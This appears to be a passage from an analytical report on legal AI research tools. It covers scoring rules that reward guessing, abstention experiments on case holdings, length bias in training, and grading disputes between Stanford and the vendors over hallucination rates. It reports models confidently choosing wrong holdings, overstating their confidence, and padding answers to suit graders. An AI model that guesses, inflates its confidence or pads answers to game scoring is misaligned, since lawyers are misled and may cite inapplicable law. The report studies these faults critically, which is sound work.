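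A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores minus *c*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero, which happens when:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*c*) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
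|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a 1% chance of being right justifies a guess. The right penalty depends on the task. A lawyer looking for possible arguments can tolerate some bad leads, while one calculating an appeal deadline would want the model to answer only when its confidence is very high. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the required confidence in their instructions, so that the same model can guess more readily on some questions than on others.

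The argument also applies to tools with a search step, because whenever the search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still scores better on average than no answer under the usual grading. But this argument about incentives does not show how much of the guessing in any particular product comes from grading. A better scoring rule also helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

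Grading has begun to change since 2025. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in law and other fields from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so *c* is 1. It also reports the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, but "guessing rate" describes it better, because it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

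Leading models differ widely on this measure. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, have guessing rates of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the best overall score (67) and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Those two figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right. The top-scoring model therefore still guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer. A low guessing rate also doesn't prove that a model knows much, since the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

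OpenAI's models show that the rate can change a lot between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. Accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of the firm's overall ranking of models and avoiding guesses 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Because the test measures recall, its figures do not show how often a legal tool guesses when it has passages to work from.

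### When the right holding is missing

Demir's main experiment, from October 2026, tested this kind of guessing on case law. It used CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case but is missing the short note that states the case's holding. The model has to choose the real holding from five candidates, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

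Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 randomly selected items out of 5,314, Demir also replaced the real holding with a similar one from another case, making "none" the correct answer. Lawyers face the same situation when a search returns real cases on the right subject but misses the one they need.

Six of the ten models were generative models, which write text. They still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where none was right. In one item, a court declined to introduce a remedy that only looked better in hindsight, and cited *In re Bernal*. All six picked a holding about a remedy that someone had not pursued in time. That holding shared some vocabulary with the excerpt but came from a different case.

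The other four were decision models, which also build on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. The company trains it to be calibrated, so about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% should be right.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
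| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
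| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but it abstained on about a quarter of the items that did contain the right holding. Each time, a lawyer would have to look for a holding the tool already had. Gemini made somewhat more wrong choices but far fewer unneeded abstentions, so many users would prefer it.

A decision model has the advantage that the user can adjust its caution by setting how high the probability of "none" must be before it abstains. But none of the four could match Gemini at the same level of caution. When Demir set pplx-decider to abstain unnecessarily as often as Gemini did, the model recognised 57.7% of the items with no right holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%.

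A generative model can also state how confident it is, but that figure may be unreliable. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it chose a holding although none of the available ones was right. That average exceeds the 83% confidence needed to justify answering under a penalty of five. Having the model abstain whenever its stated confidence was below 90% reduced its wrong choices considerably, but finding a useful cut-off requires test questions with known answers.

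The study also illustrates why accuracy is a poor measure of caution. Demir trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the correct answers and another only on Jev's probabilities. The copy trained on correct answers was more accurate overall (75% versus 64%), but when no listed holding was right, it chose one more often (38% versus 31% of the time). Its higher accuracy came mostly from abstaining less often when the right holding was listed.

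### Checking one model with another

Two imperfect models can do better together if they make different mistakes. Demir tested an "agreement gate", which accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chooses the same option. Otherwise, a person reviews the item.

| Result, as a share of 3,720 items | Gemini alone | With the agreement gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
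| Unneeded review (the right holding was listed) | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The gate halved wrong citations and added only about 1% to the cost of running Gemini. For every 100 items, it prevented nine wrong citations and caused nearly ten unneeded reviews. On these figures, it is worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least 1.1 times as much harm as an unneeded review. That seems likely for a court filing, where a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and a review takes only the time to look something up.

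Demir knows of no estimate of the real cost ratio in legal research and used illustrative ratios of one, five and ten. At a ratio of ten, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. A firm would have to decide whether a tool is still worth using if it sends half its questions to a person.

These results are weak evidence of how often the best current models make such mistakes, because Demir mainly tested small or cheap models and ran the generative ones at the lowest reasoning setting available above none. More reasoning might help, although Demir cites a study in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.

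The experiment also tests only one way an authority can be missing, and an artificial one. An overruled case, or one from the wrong state, may fully support the proposition and still not govern. Two models that compare only the wording of the holding could agree on such a case, and the gate would let it through.

### Why answers include extra law

The incentive to guess helps explain why a tool cites something when it should cite nothing. It is less obvious why a tool that has found the right rule adds several more.

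One likely reason is that training rewards length. Developers often have people or other models compare two answers to the same question, then train the model to produce answers more like the winner. If the judges tend to favour longer answers, the model learns to write them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this preference in a popular test that used a language model as the judge. Telling a model to be more verbose raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%.

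More recently, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Across the features, the models that score answers during training gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature in over 60% of the pairs, and their rankings often differed from people's. Neither study tested legal research tools, so it is an inference that the same preference makes those tools add statutes and cases. The inference is plausible because citing another authority is an easy way to make a legal answer longer and seem more complete.

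Grading by checklist could have the same effect. If a grader awards a point for each expected rule and deducts nothing for irrelevant ones, the penalty *c* for each extra rule is zero, and including any rule with even a small chance of being on the list raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about right-or-wrong grading, which gives a model no credit for leaving out doubtful details.

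Adding law nobody asked for makes an answer more likely to contain an error. If each of ten statements has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Magesh and colleagues give answer length as one reason why Westlaw's tool had the highest error rate of the three legal research tools they tested in 2024. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so they contained more statements that could be false and took longer to check. The researchers put the same questions to all three tools, so the length of an answer depends partly on the product.

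Vague questions are another cause. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Legal questions often leave out more than that. "How long do I have to appeal?" does not identify the court, the type of proceeding or the parties. A tool can assume the most common situation, ask for the missing facts, or list the deadline for every situation it can identify. The list will probably contain the right deadline, but most of it will not apply to the user. Asking for the missing facts would often be better, but right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that either.

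Instructions can also lead a model to add law the question doesn't need. A lawyer who asks for "a thorough analysis with all relevant authority" has requested a broad answer, but the provider may include a similar request in its standing instructions without the lawyer knowing. When Magesh and colleagues tested GPT-4 for comparison with the legal tools, they told it to cite case law. Such an instruction encourages a model to find a case even when the text of a rule is enough. It could lead a tool to cite *Robinson*, the criminal case about late notices of appeal, in support of the 30-day civil deadline.

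Asking for a short answer does not always stop a model from adding more. Demir told the generative models to reply with only the letter of the option they chose, or "none", but some still wrote an explanation first, so Demir had to use software that forced the reply into a fixed format.

### When a lawyer wants the extra law

Banning unrequested authority would remove some of the most useful parts of an answer, because lawyers cannot ask about a rule they do not know exists. In the appeal example, a tool limited to the literal question would answer "30 days" without mentioning the 60-day period or the effect of a motion for a new trial.

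Unrequested law can also correct a mistake in the question. One 2024 test question contained the mistaken premise that a six-year time limit might apply to workers who sue over retaliation under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Congress had already amended the statute to clarify the limit. Lexis+ AI explained the error and cited the updated section, which was more useful than a direct answer.

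Magesh and colleagues counted citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, but they acknowledge that even an overruled case can be a starting point for research. It may discuss the issue in detail or lead to the decision that replaced it. They did not measure how useful such citations are in practice, which would require a study of lawyers at work.

A reasonable test is whether an addition could change the answer, given facts the lawyer may have left out. The 60-day period passes this test because the lawyer did not say who the other party was, but the 14-day period for criminal defendants fails because the lawyer said the case was civil. Some lawyers may still want to see the criminal rule, for example if their client also faces prosecution.

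A clear layout could serve both groups. The tool could give the governing rule first, followed by any conditions that would change the result. It could put other law in a collapsed list under a heading such as "Related rules that do not govern this question", with a short reason for each entry, such as "Rule 4(b): 14 days, for defendants in criminal cases." A lawyer with a related criminal matter could open the list, which a lawyer in a hurry could ignore.

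Sorting the rules correctly requires the same judgement as choosing which to leave out, so the tool will sometimes get it wrong. In an appeal about *coram nobis*, it might wrongly treat the case as criminal and list the governing 60-day period among the rules that do not apply. But the lawyer could still find the period in the answer, which they couldn't do if the tool had left it out.

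## How irrelevant citations are graded and how often tools produce them

Published error rates for legal research tools depend heavily on what the graders counted as errors. If a tool gives the right deadline but adds accurate but unnecessary citations to three statutes, graders in one study would mark the answer accurate, while graders in another might deduct a few points for length.

### Correct, grounded and misgrounded answers

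In their 2024 tests, Magesh and colleagues graded every answer in two steps, starting with correctness. An answer was correct if it was factually right and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. One false statement made it incorrect, even if that statement did not affect the result. An answer that was true but irrelevant counted as a refusal, as if the tool had declined to respond.

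The graders then checked the sources for the "key factual propositions" in each correct answer, meaning the statements that matter to the question. An answer was grounded if valid references to relevant legal documents supported those statements, ungrounded if the statements had no citation, and misgrounded if it misinterpreted a cited source or relied on one that did not apply. The paper illustrates the grades with a question about whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

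| Answer | Grade | Final category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

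Computer scientists use "grounded" differently, to mean that an answer follows the documents the model received, whether or not those were the right documents. Suppose a lawyer asks how long an injured person has to sue in Oklahoma, and the search returns the Texas statute. Both states allow two years for most personal injury claims, so a model that copies the Texas period gets the right number. A computer scientist could call that answer grounded, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded, because Texas law does not govern the claim. A vendor's "groundedness" score may therefore not measure whether the cited law applies.

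The restriction to key statements also affects what the study could find. The five answers to the question about civil appeals would probably receive these grades:

| Answer to the civil appeal question | Likely category |
|---|---|
| 30 days, plus a labelled aside about the 14 days in criminal cases | Accurate |
| "30 days under Rule 4(a) and 14 days under Rule 4(b)", without labels | Accurate or hallucinated, depending on how the grader reads the second half |
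| 14 days, citing the criminal rule | Hallucinated |
| 60 days, citing North Dakota's old rule | Hallucinated |
| 30 days, citing the right rule and *Robinson*, the criminal case | Hallucinated |

The labelled aside doesn't count against the tool, and nine more like it wouldn't either. But if one of the ten contained a mistake, the whole answer would count as hallucinated. So the study could detect unrequested authority only when the tool also got it wrong.

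### Citation precision and recall

A grade for the whole answer also hides how many of its citations belong there. Two measures from research on search engines count the citations one by one:

citation precision = cited authorities that belong in the answer / all cited authorities

citation recall = cited authorities that belong in the answer / all authorities that belong in the answer

Suppose six authorities belong in an answer, and the tool cites eight, including five of those six. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/6, or 83.3%. The lawyer must discard three citations and find the missing authority.

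A tool can raise its recall by citing more. If it cited 20 authorities, including all six that belong, its recall would be 100% and its precision 30%. Benchmarks often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The eight-citation answer scores 71% and the 20-citation answer 46%. An answer with just three citations, all of which belong, scores 67%, slightly less than the eight-citation answer with its three useless citations.

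Neither measure reflects how serious a mistake is, even though the missing authority may decide the case and the three extra ones may be harmless asides. If no authority answers the question, recall is undefined because there is nothing to find, so tests of abstention, such as Demir's, must count those questions separately.

Both measures also require a list of the authorities that belong in the answer. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tests whether language models can name the right cases without a search step. Phala's *Legal Citation Benchmark*, a demonstration leaderboard from the company where Yin and Zhou work, calculates precision and recall for such questions. A language model extracts each citation from the answer and compares it with the list. A suitable case that is not on the list therefore lowers precision as much as an irrelevant one. This is a bigger problem for a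 question about negligence, where dozens of cases may support the same point, than for a question about a deadline in one rule.

### The 2024 tests of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers and did not calculate precision or recall. They prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024. By then they had run only one of the questions on the tools, so they could not have chosen the others because a tool had answered them badly. They finished testing Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a search step by April 22. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from May 23 to 27.

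The largest group, 80 questions, covered general legal research, such as bar exam problems and definitions of doctrines. Another 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or date. One asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 22 had a false premise, such as one that asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. The other 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

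Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, regraded a random sample of 48 and chose the same final category for 85.4% of them, or 41 answers. Graders would sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The trained graders disagreed on about one answer in seven. Their kappa was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which is good for legal work. Together, these figures imply that the graders would have agreed on about 37% of the answers by chance.

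| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, without a search step | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer to most questions because it searched only the publisher's practice guides. When it gave a complete answer, that answer was wrong or misgrounded about as often as GPT-4's.

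Questions that depended on jurisdiction or date should be the most likely to draw inapplicable authority. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 41% of them, compared with 34% of the general questions, and Ask Practical Law AI on 26%, compared with 14%. The rates for Lexis+ AI were almost the same (19% and 20%). A study of general chatbots suggests that location also affects the hallucination rate. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, Curran and colleagues gave three 2024 models the same legal scenarios and changed only the location. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

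Magesh and colleagues also tested what happens when the irrelevant law is in the question. They took ten questions about legal doctrines and put an unrelated definition in front of each. For example, they put a passage about how property passes to the state when someone dies without heirs before a question about the "near miss doctrine". The extra passage did not change how often any product hallucinated. With or without it, Westlaw hallucinated three times out of ten, Lexis+ AI once and Ask Practical Law AI never, though Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a complete answer to either version. Ten questions are too few to rule out an effect. The definitions were also on obviously different subjects, whereas a search tends to return passages that closely resemble the right one.

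### How often inapplicable authority was the cause

For each hallucinated answer, the researchers compared the text with the list of retrieved documents and assigned one or more likely causes. One cause was inapplicable authority, including overruled cases. The paper reports the share of hallucinated answers with this cause, which can be used to calculate a rough share of all 202 questions.

| Product, spring 2024 | Hallucinated answers | Share involving inapplicable authority | Rough share of all questions |
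|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 | 38% | 6% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 | 23% | 7.5% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 | 34% | 6% |

Westlaw has the lowest share in the third column and the highest in the fourth because it had almost twice as many hallucinated answers. The products differ by only a few answers, though. With 202 questions, a rate of 6% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the figures do not show that any of the three was better at avoiding inapplicable authority.

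An answer can have more than one cause, so the percentages can total more than 100%. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers and reasoning errors to 28%, and the percentages for all causes total 119%. An answer that cited the wrong statute because the search had missed the right one could count under both retrieval and inapplicable authority. The kappa of 0.77 does not cover these causes, which are harder to judge than the final categories because the vendors' systems are closed. The figures also leave out accurate but unnecessary citations, since the researchers assigned causes only to hallucinated answers.

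### What the vendors claimed and how they replied

Before the tests, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and one of its executives said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero".

The meaning of these claims depends on how "hallucination" is defined. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are completely false. LexisNexis's promise covered its links, which usually led to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also keep that promise. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests and said that its "promise is not perfection".

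The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the law librarian Greg Lambert, who complained that the researchers had tested a practice guide product, Ask Practical Law AI, instead of the research tool. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson made the same objection in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, calling Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work". The criticism was fair, but the company had turned down three requests from the researchers for access to that tool. It granted access after the first version came out. When tested, Westlaw's tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

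LexisNexis used the first results in its marketing, highlighting in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's. Lerner reported that the company also told Law360 Pulse its internal research had found a lower hallucination rate. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that companies should provide evidence for such claims rather than leave that to academics.

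Thomson Reuters responded to the updated study in June, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the company's internal tests showed an accuracy rate of about 90%. The tests used hundreds of questions of the kind its customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that Stanford found a higher error rate because its study included types of question that Westlaw rarely or never receives.

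Dahn did not name those types, but the study's breakdown allows a rough check. Removing the most artificial questions, those with a false premise and those asking for simple facts, leaves 150. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 56 of these (37%, compared with 33% overall) and answered 45% accurately, compared with 42% overall. The artificial questions therefore explain very little of the gap between 42% and 90%.

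The remaining questions may still have been harder than a typical customer's. Magesh and colleagues say they made the test challenging on purpose and that their rate is not an estimate for everyday use, because only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. The two sides may also have counted different things. Dahn did not define "accuracy" in his reply, so the 90% may include correct answers that cited a source that did not apply.

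Two months later, Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that error rates lump very different mistakes together. He accepted that customers may worry as much about real cases that don't fit the question as about invented ones, but he rated an incorrect reference in an otherwise correct answer low-risk because a researcher who reads the source will notice. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by two of the study's authors, suggests that a correct statement with a source that does not support it may be more harmful than an invented case, since an authoritative-looking citation can make users trust the answer too much.

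Dahn is right about a citation like *Robinson*, because a lawyer who opens the case will see that it concerns criminal defendants. His argument is weaker where the source confirms the statement but does not apply to the question. A lawyer who opens the Texas statute will find the two-year period given in the answer, and will see the mistake only by also asking whether Texas law applies. The next time, the two states' periods may differ. Dahn acknowledges that reading the cited sources does not always expose an answer that is entirely wrong.

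### The Vals study of 2025

*VLAIR* (2025), a later study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, used a more gradual scale. In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

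Accuracy made up 50% of the score, citation quality 40%, and clarity and form 10%. The scoring guide implies the following deductions for irrelevant or unsuitable law.

| Problem in an otherwise perfect answer | Points lost out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Extra authority that is relevant and valid | 0 |
| Too many words for the question | 5 |
| Weaker authority, for example from a non-binding jurisdiction or since amended | about 13 |
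| Some of the expected citations, plus others that do not support the answer | about 27 |
| No citation that supports the answer | 40 |

The civil appeal answer that cites *Robinson* might lose 27 points on this scale, but Magesh and colleagues would class the whole answer as hallucinated. The two studies' scores are therefore not comparable, and the higher figures in 2025 are not proof that tools improved.

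The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the three legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on citations. The accuracy scores are averages of points, so they don't show how many answers contained errors, though LLRX took them to mean that roughly one in five did. An average of 80% could result from four-fifths of the answers getting all three accuracy points and the rest getting none, or from 40% getting three points and 60% getting two, in which case most answers had a flaw.

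Some of the sample questions illustrate the use of inapplicable authority. One asked whether California law lets investors cancel a purchase or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products misread it as a real estate question, failed to find the right provisions, or both, and scored between 3% and 80%. Both fields have brokers and sponsors, so the wrong law can closely match the wording of the question.

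Another question asked for two new thresholds in a commodities regulation. Every participant answered correctly, but some were marked down slightly for adding more than such a specific question needed. Short answers could also lose points. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave a short answer that left out the main exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products covered the exceptions at length and scored 80% to 100%.

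Vals made it easier to find the right jurisdiction by adding instructions such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." A lawyer in a hurry may not include such an instruction. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's did not fall. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, and Vals discovered this too late to run it again. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers noticed the mistake and applied the correct law. This is only one question, but it suggests that a tool can apply the right state's law even when the instruction names the wrong one.

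Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the two biggest publishers are missing from the results. Vals allowed vendors to withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals also discloses that one or more participants are its customers.

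### Surveys of all fifty states

Lawyers for national companies often need a list of every state that has a certain kind of law. These surveys are a useful test for irrelevant citations because a grader can check each state separately. A false positive is a state or statute that the tool lists even though it does not fit the description. A false negative is one that fits but that the tool leaves out.

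The Vals study contained one such question, which asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The model answer named three: Colorado, Maryland and New York. Suppose a tool lists five states, including Maryland and New York but not Colorado. Its answer has three false positives and one false negative, so its precision is 40% and its recall 67%. A hospital chain that relied on it would prepare forms for three states that do not require them and break the law in Colorado.

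Accuracy per state would be misleading here. A tool that found no laws would be right about 47 of the 50 states, or 94%, despite missing every law the client needs to know about. The five-state list is much more useful, but it would be right about only 46.

The model answer described the law as of March 2025 and noted that Colorado's programme would end on July 1. Vals collected the tools' answers after July 1, so a tool that listed Colorado without mentioning the repeal would have matched the model answer's count of three states but cited law no longer in force. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in effect, but it cited an article and no statutes. None of the legal products identified Colorado's programme or its repeal. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source. Vals thinks a workflow built to search each state's law in turn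 would do much better, but it did not test one.

### Evidence on the tools of 2026

The products have changed a great deal since these tests. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the Stanford study does not cover the CoCounsel product released in August 2025 or LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, but one brief cannot show how often this happens.

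Vals AI's newer benchmark, *Legal Research Bench*, tests AI models, not the Westlaw or Lexis products. Practising lawyers wrote a checklist for each question, averaging about nine items. A model passes a question only if a language model acting as judge finds every item in the answer. The lawyers listed only what a correct answer must contain, so an answer that satisfies every item but also cites irrelevant statutes would apparently still pass.

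Newer models probably make fewer reasoning errors, which contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's 2024 tool. Inapplicable authority also depends on the search step and on how well the provider has labelled its documents, so a better model alone may not reduce it as much. If so, inapplicable authority would now account for a larger share of a smaller number of errors. Testing this would require running the current products on new questions and publishing the causes of the errors as well as the total.

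### How to measure unrequested authority

None of these studies counts unrequested authority separately. The closest measure is the Vals deduction for wordiness, but an answer can also lose those points for a rambling explanation that adds no law. Precision is also close, but it does not distinguish a harmless aside from a rule taken from the wrong state.

A proper measurement would need to record separately, for each citation, whether the authority applies to the lawyer's case and whether the question called for it. All four combinations are possible in the civil appeal example.

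| | The question called for it | The question did not call for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies to the case** | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), the 30-day period | Rule 4(a)(5), on extensions of time |
| **Does not apply to the case** | Rule 4(b), if the lawyer asked how criminal appeals differ | Rule 4(b), if the lawyer did not ask |

Graders would also have to mark useful warnings about facts the lawyer left out, such as the 60-day period in cases against the government, so that tools are not penalized for them. To keep the standard consistent, lawyers could list the required authorities and the relevant missing facts before they see any answers. The tools would still cite sources that nobody expected. Graders could pool these and label them afterwards without knowing which tool cited them. Two people should label each citation independently. They would probably agree less often than the graders in the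 2024 study, because lawyers disagree more about what is useful than about what is true.

Asking each question with and without key facts would help separate caution from padding. "How long do I have to appeal?" justifies listing several deadlines. If the question also states that the case is a federal civil suit between two private companies, the answer should omit most of them. If a tool gives the same list both times, missing facts don't explain the list's length.

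The results should include both the number of unrequested citations per answer and their share of all citations. Suppose one tool cites three authorities, one of them unrequested, and another cites twelve, two of them unrequested. The second tool has the lower share (17% against 33%) but gives the lawyer twice as many unneeded sources to read.

Such a study would also have to be larger than the one from 2024. If about 6% of answers contain a given fault, estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 540 questions, and to within one point about 2,200. At eight citations per answer, each grader would have to label more than 4,000 citations per tool even in the smaller test. Ideally the questions would be a random sample of those lawyers actually ask, with client details removed. Westlaw's customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to its AI tool by August 2024,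 according to Dahn, but only the company could sample from them.

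## What it costs a lawyer to check an answer

Before relying on an answer, a lawyer has to make five checks to find out whether all of its citations apply. Software can do much of the first three, but the last two depend on the client's facts and on law that may not appear in the answer.

### The five checks

Suppose a New York business buys a defective machine, and its lawyer asks a research tool how long the business has to sue the seller for breach of contract. The tool answers "six years" and cites section 213(2) of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules.

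The lawyer first checks that the source exists, and the link opens section 213. If the source is a case, the lawyer also checks that the name and citation belong to the same decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose volume and page number lead to an unrelated case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

The lawyer next checks whether the source is in force. A citator would show that section 213(2) is. If the events happened some time ago, the lawyer may also need the version that applied then.

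The third check is whether the source supports the statement. Section 213(2) does set a six-year period for contract claims. Cases take longer to check than statutes, because the lawyer has to find the passage and confirm that it states the court's holding rather than a party's argument or a dissent.

The citation fails only at the fourth check, which is whether the source governs this court, date, type of proceeding and set of facts. Section 213(2) makes an exception for Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods and generally gives the buyer four years from delivery. A machine counts as goods, but if the seller also agreed to install and maintain it, the lawyer has to decide whether the contract was mainly for goods or services, which a citator can't do.

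Finally, the lawyer has to check whether the answer omits any controlling authority. Here the missing authority is section 2-725 of the Code, which sets the four-year period. A lawyer who overlooks it and first meets the client three and a half years after delivery will think that two and a half years remain to sue, when only six months remain.

| Check | What a working link settles | What a citator settles | What the lawyer still has to do |
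|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Usually everything | Usually everything | Match the name to the citation |
| Is it in force? | Nothing | Most of it | Read any negative decisions and find the version for the right date |
| Does it support the statement? | Nothing, but it opens the text | Little | Read the passage in context |
| Does it govern the question? | Nothing | Little | Compare the source's scope with the client's facts |
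| Is controlling authority missing? | Nothing | Some, by listing later authorities that cite the source | Search independently |

This order puts the quick checks first, but part of the fourth check is even quicker. A case citation usually gives the court and year, so a lawyer with a federal procedural question can set aside a North Dakota decision without opening it.

The fifth check is the hardest to finish. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors of commission, such as a misstated holding, from errors of omission, such as a missed controlling case. A lawyer can check errors of commission against the record. Nothing in the answer points to an omission, so Williams argues that a lawyer can find one only by redoing the research.

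A cited source can lead the lawyer to one that the answer left out. For example, section 213(2) mentions Article 2, and a citator may list a later case that changed the rule. But these leads help only when the tool's answer is already close to the right law. For more assurance, the lawyer needs to search independently of the tool's answer, for instance in a practice guide's chapter on time limits.

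### How the cost grows with the number of citations

If each citation has the same independent probability *p* of being inapplicable, the chance that an answer with *n* citations contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative probability of 5% and an illustrative six minutes to check each citation.

| Citations | Chance of at least one inapplicable citation | Average number of inapplicable citations | Checking time |
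|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.2 | 24 minutes |
| 12 | 46% | 0.6 | 72 minutes |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 120 minutes |

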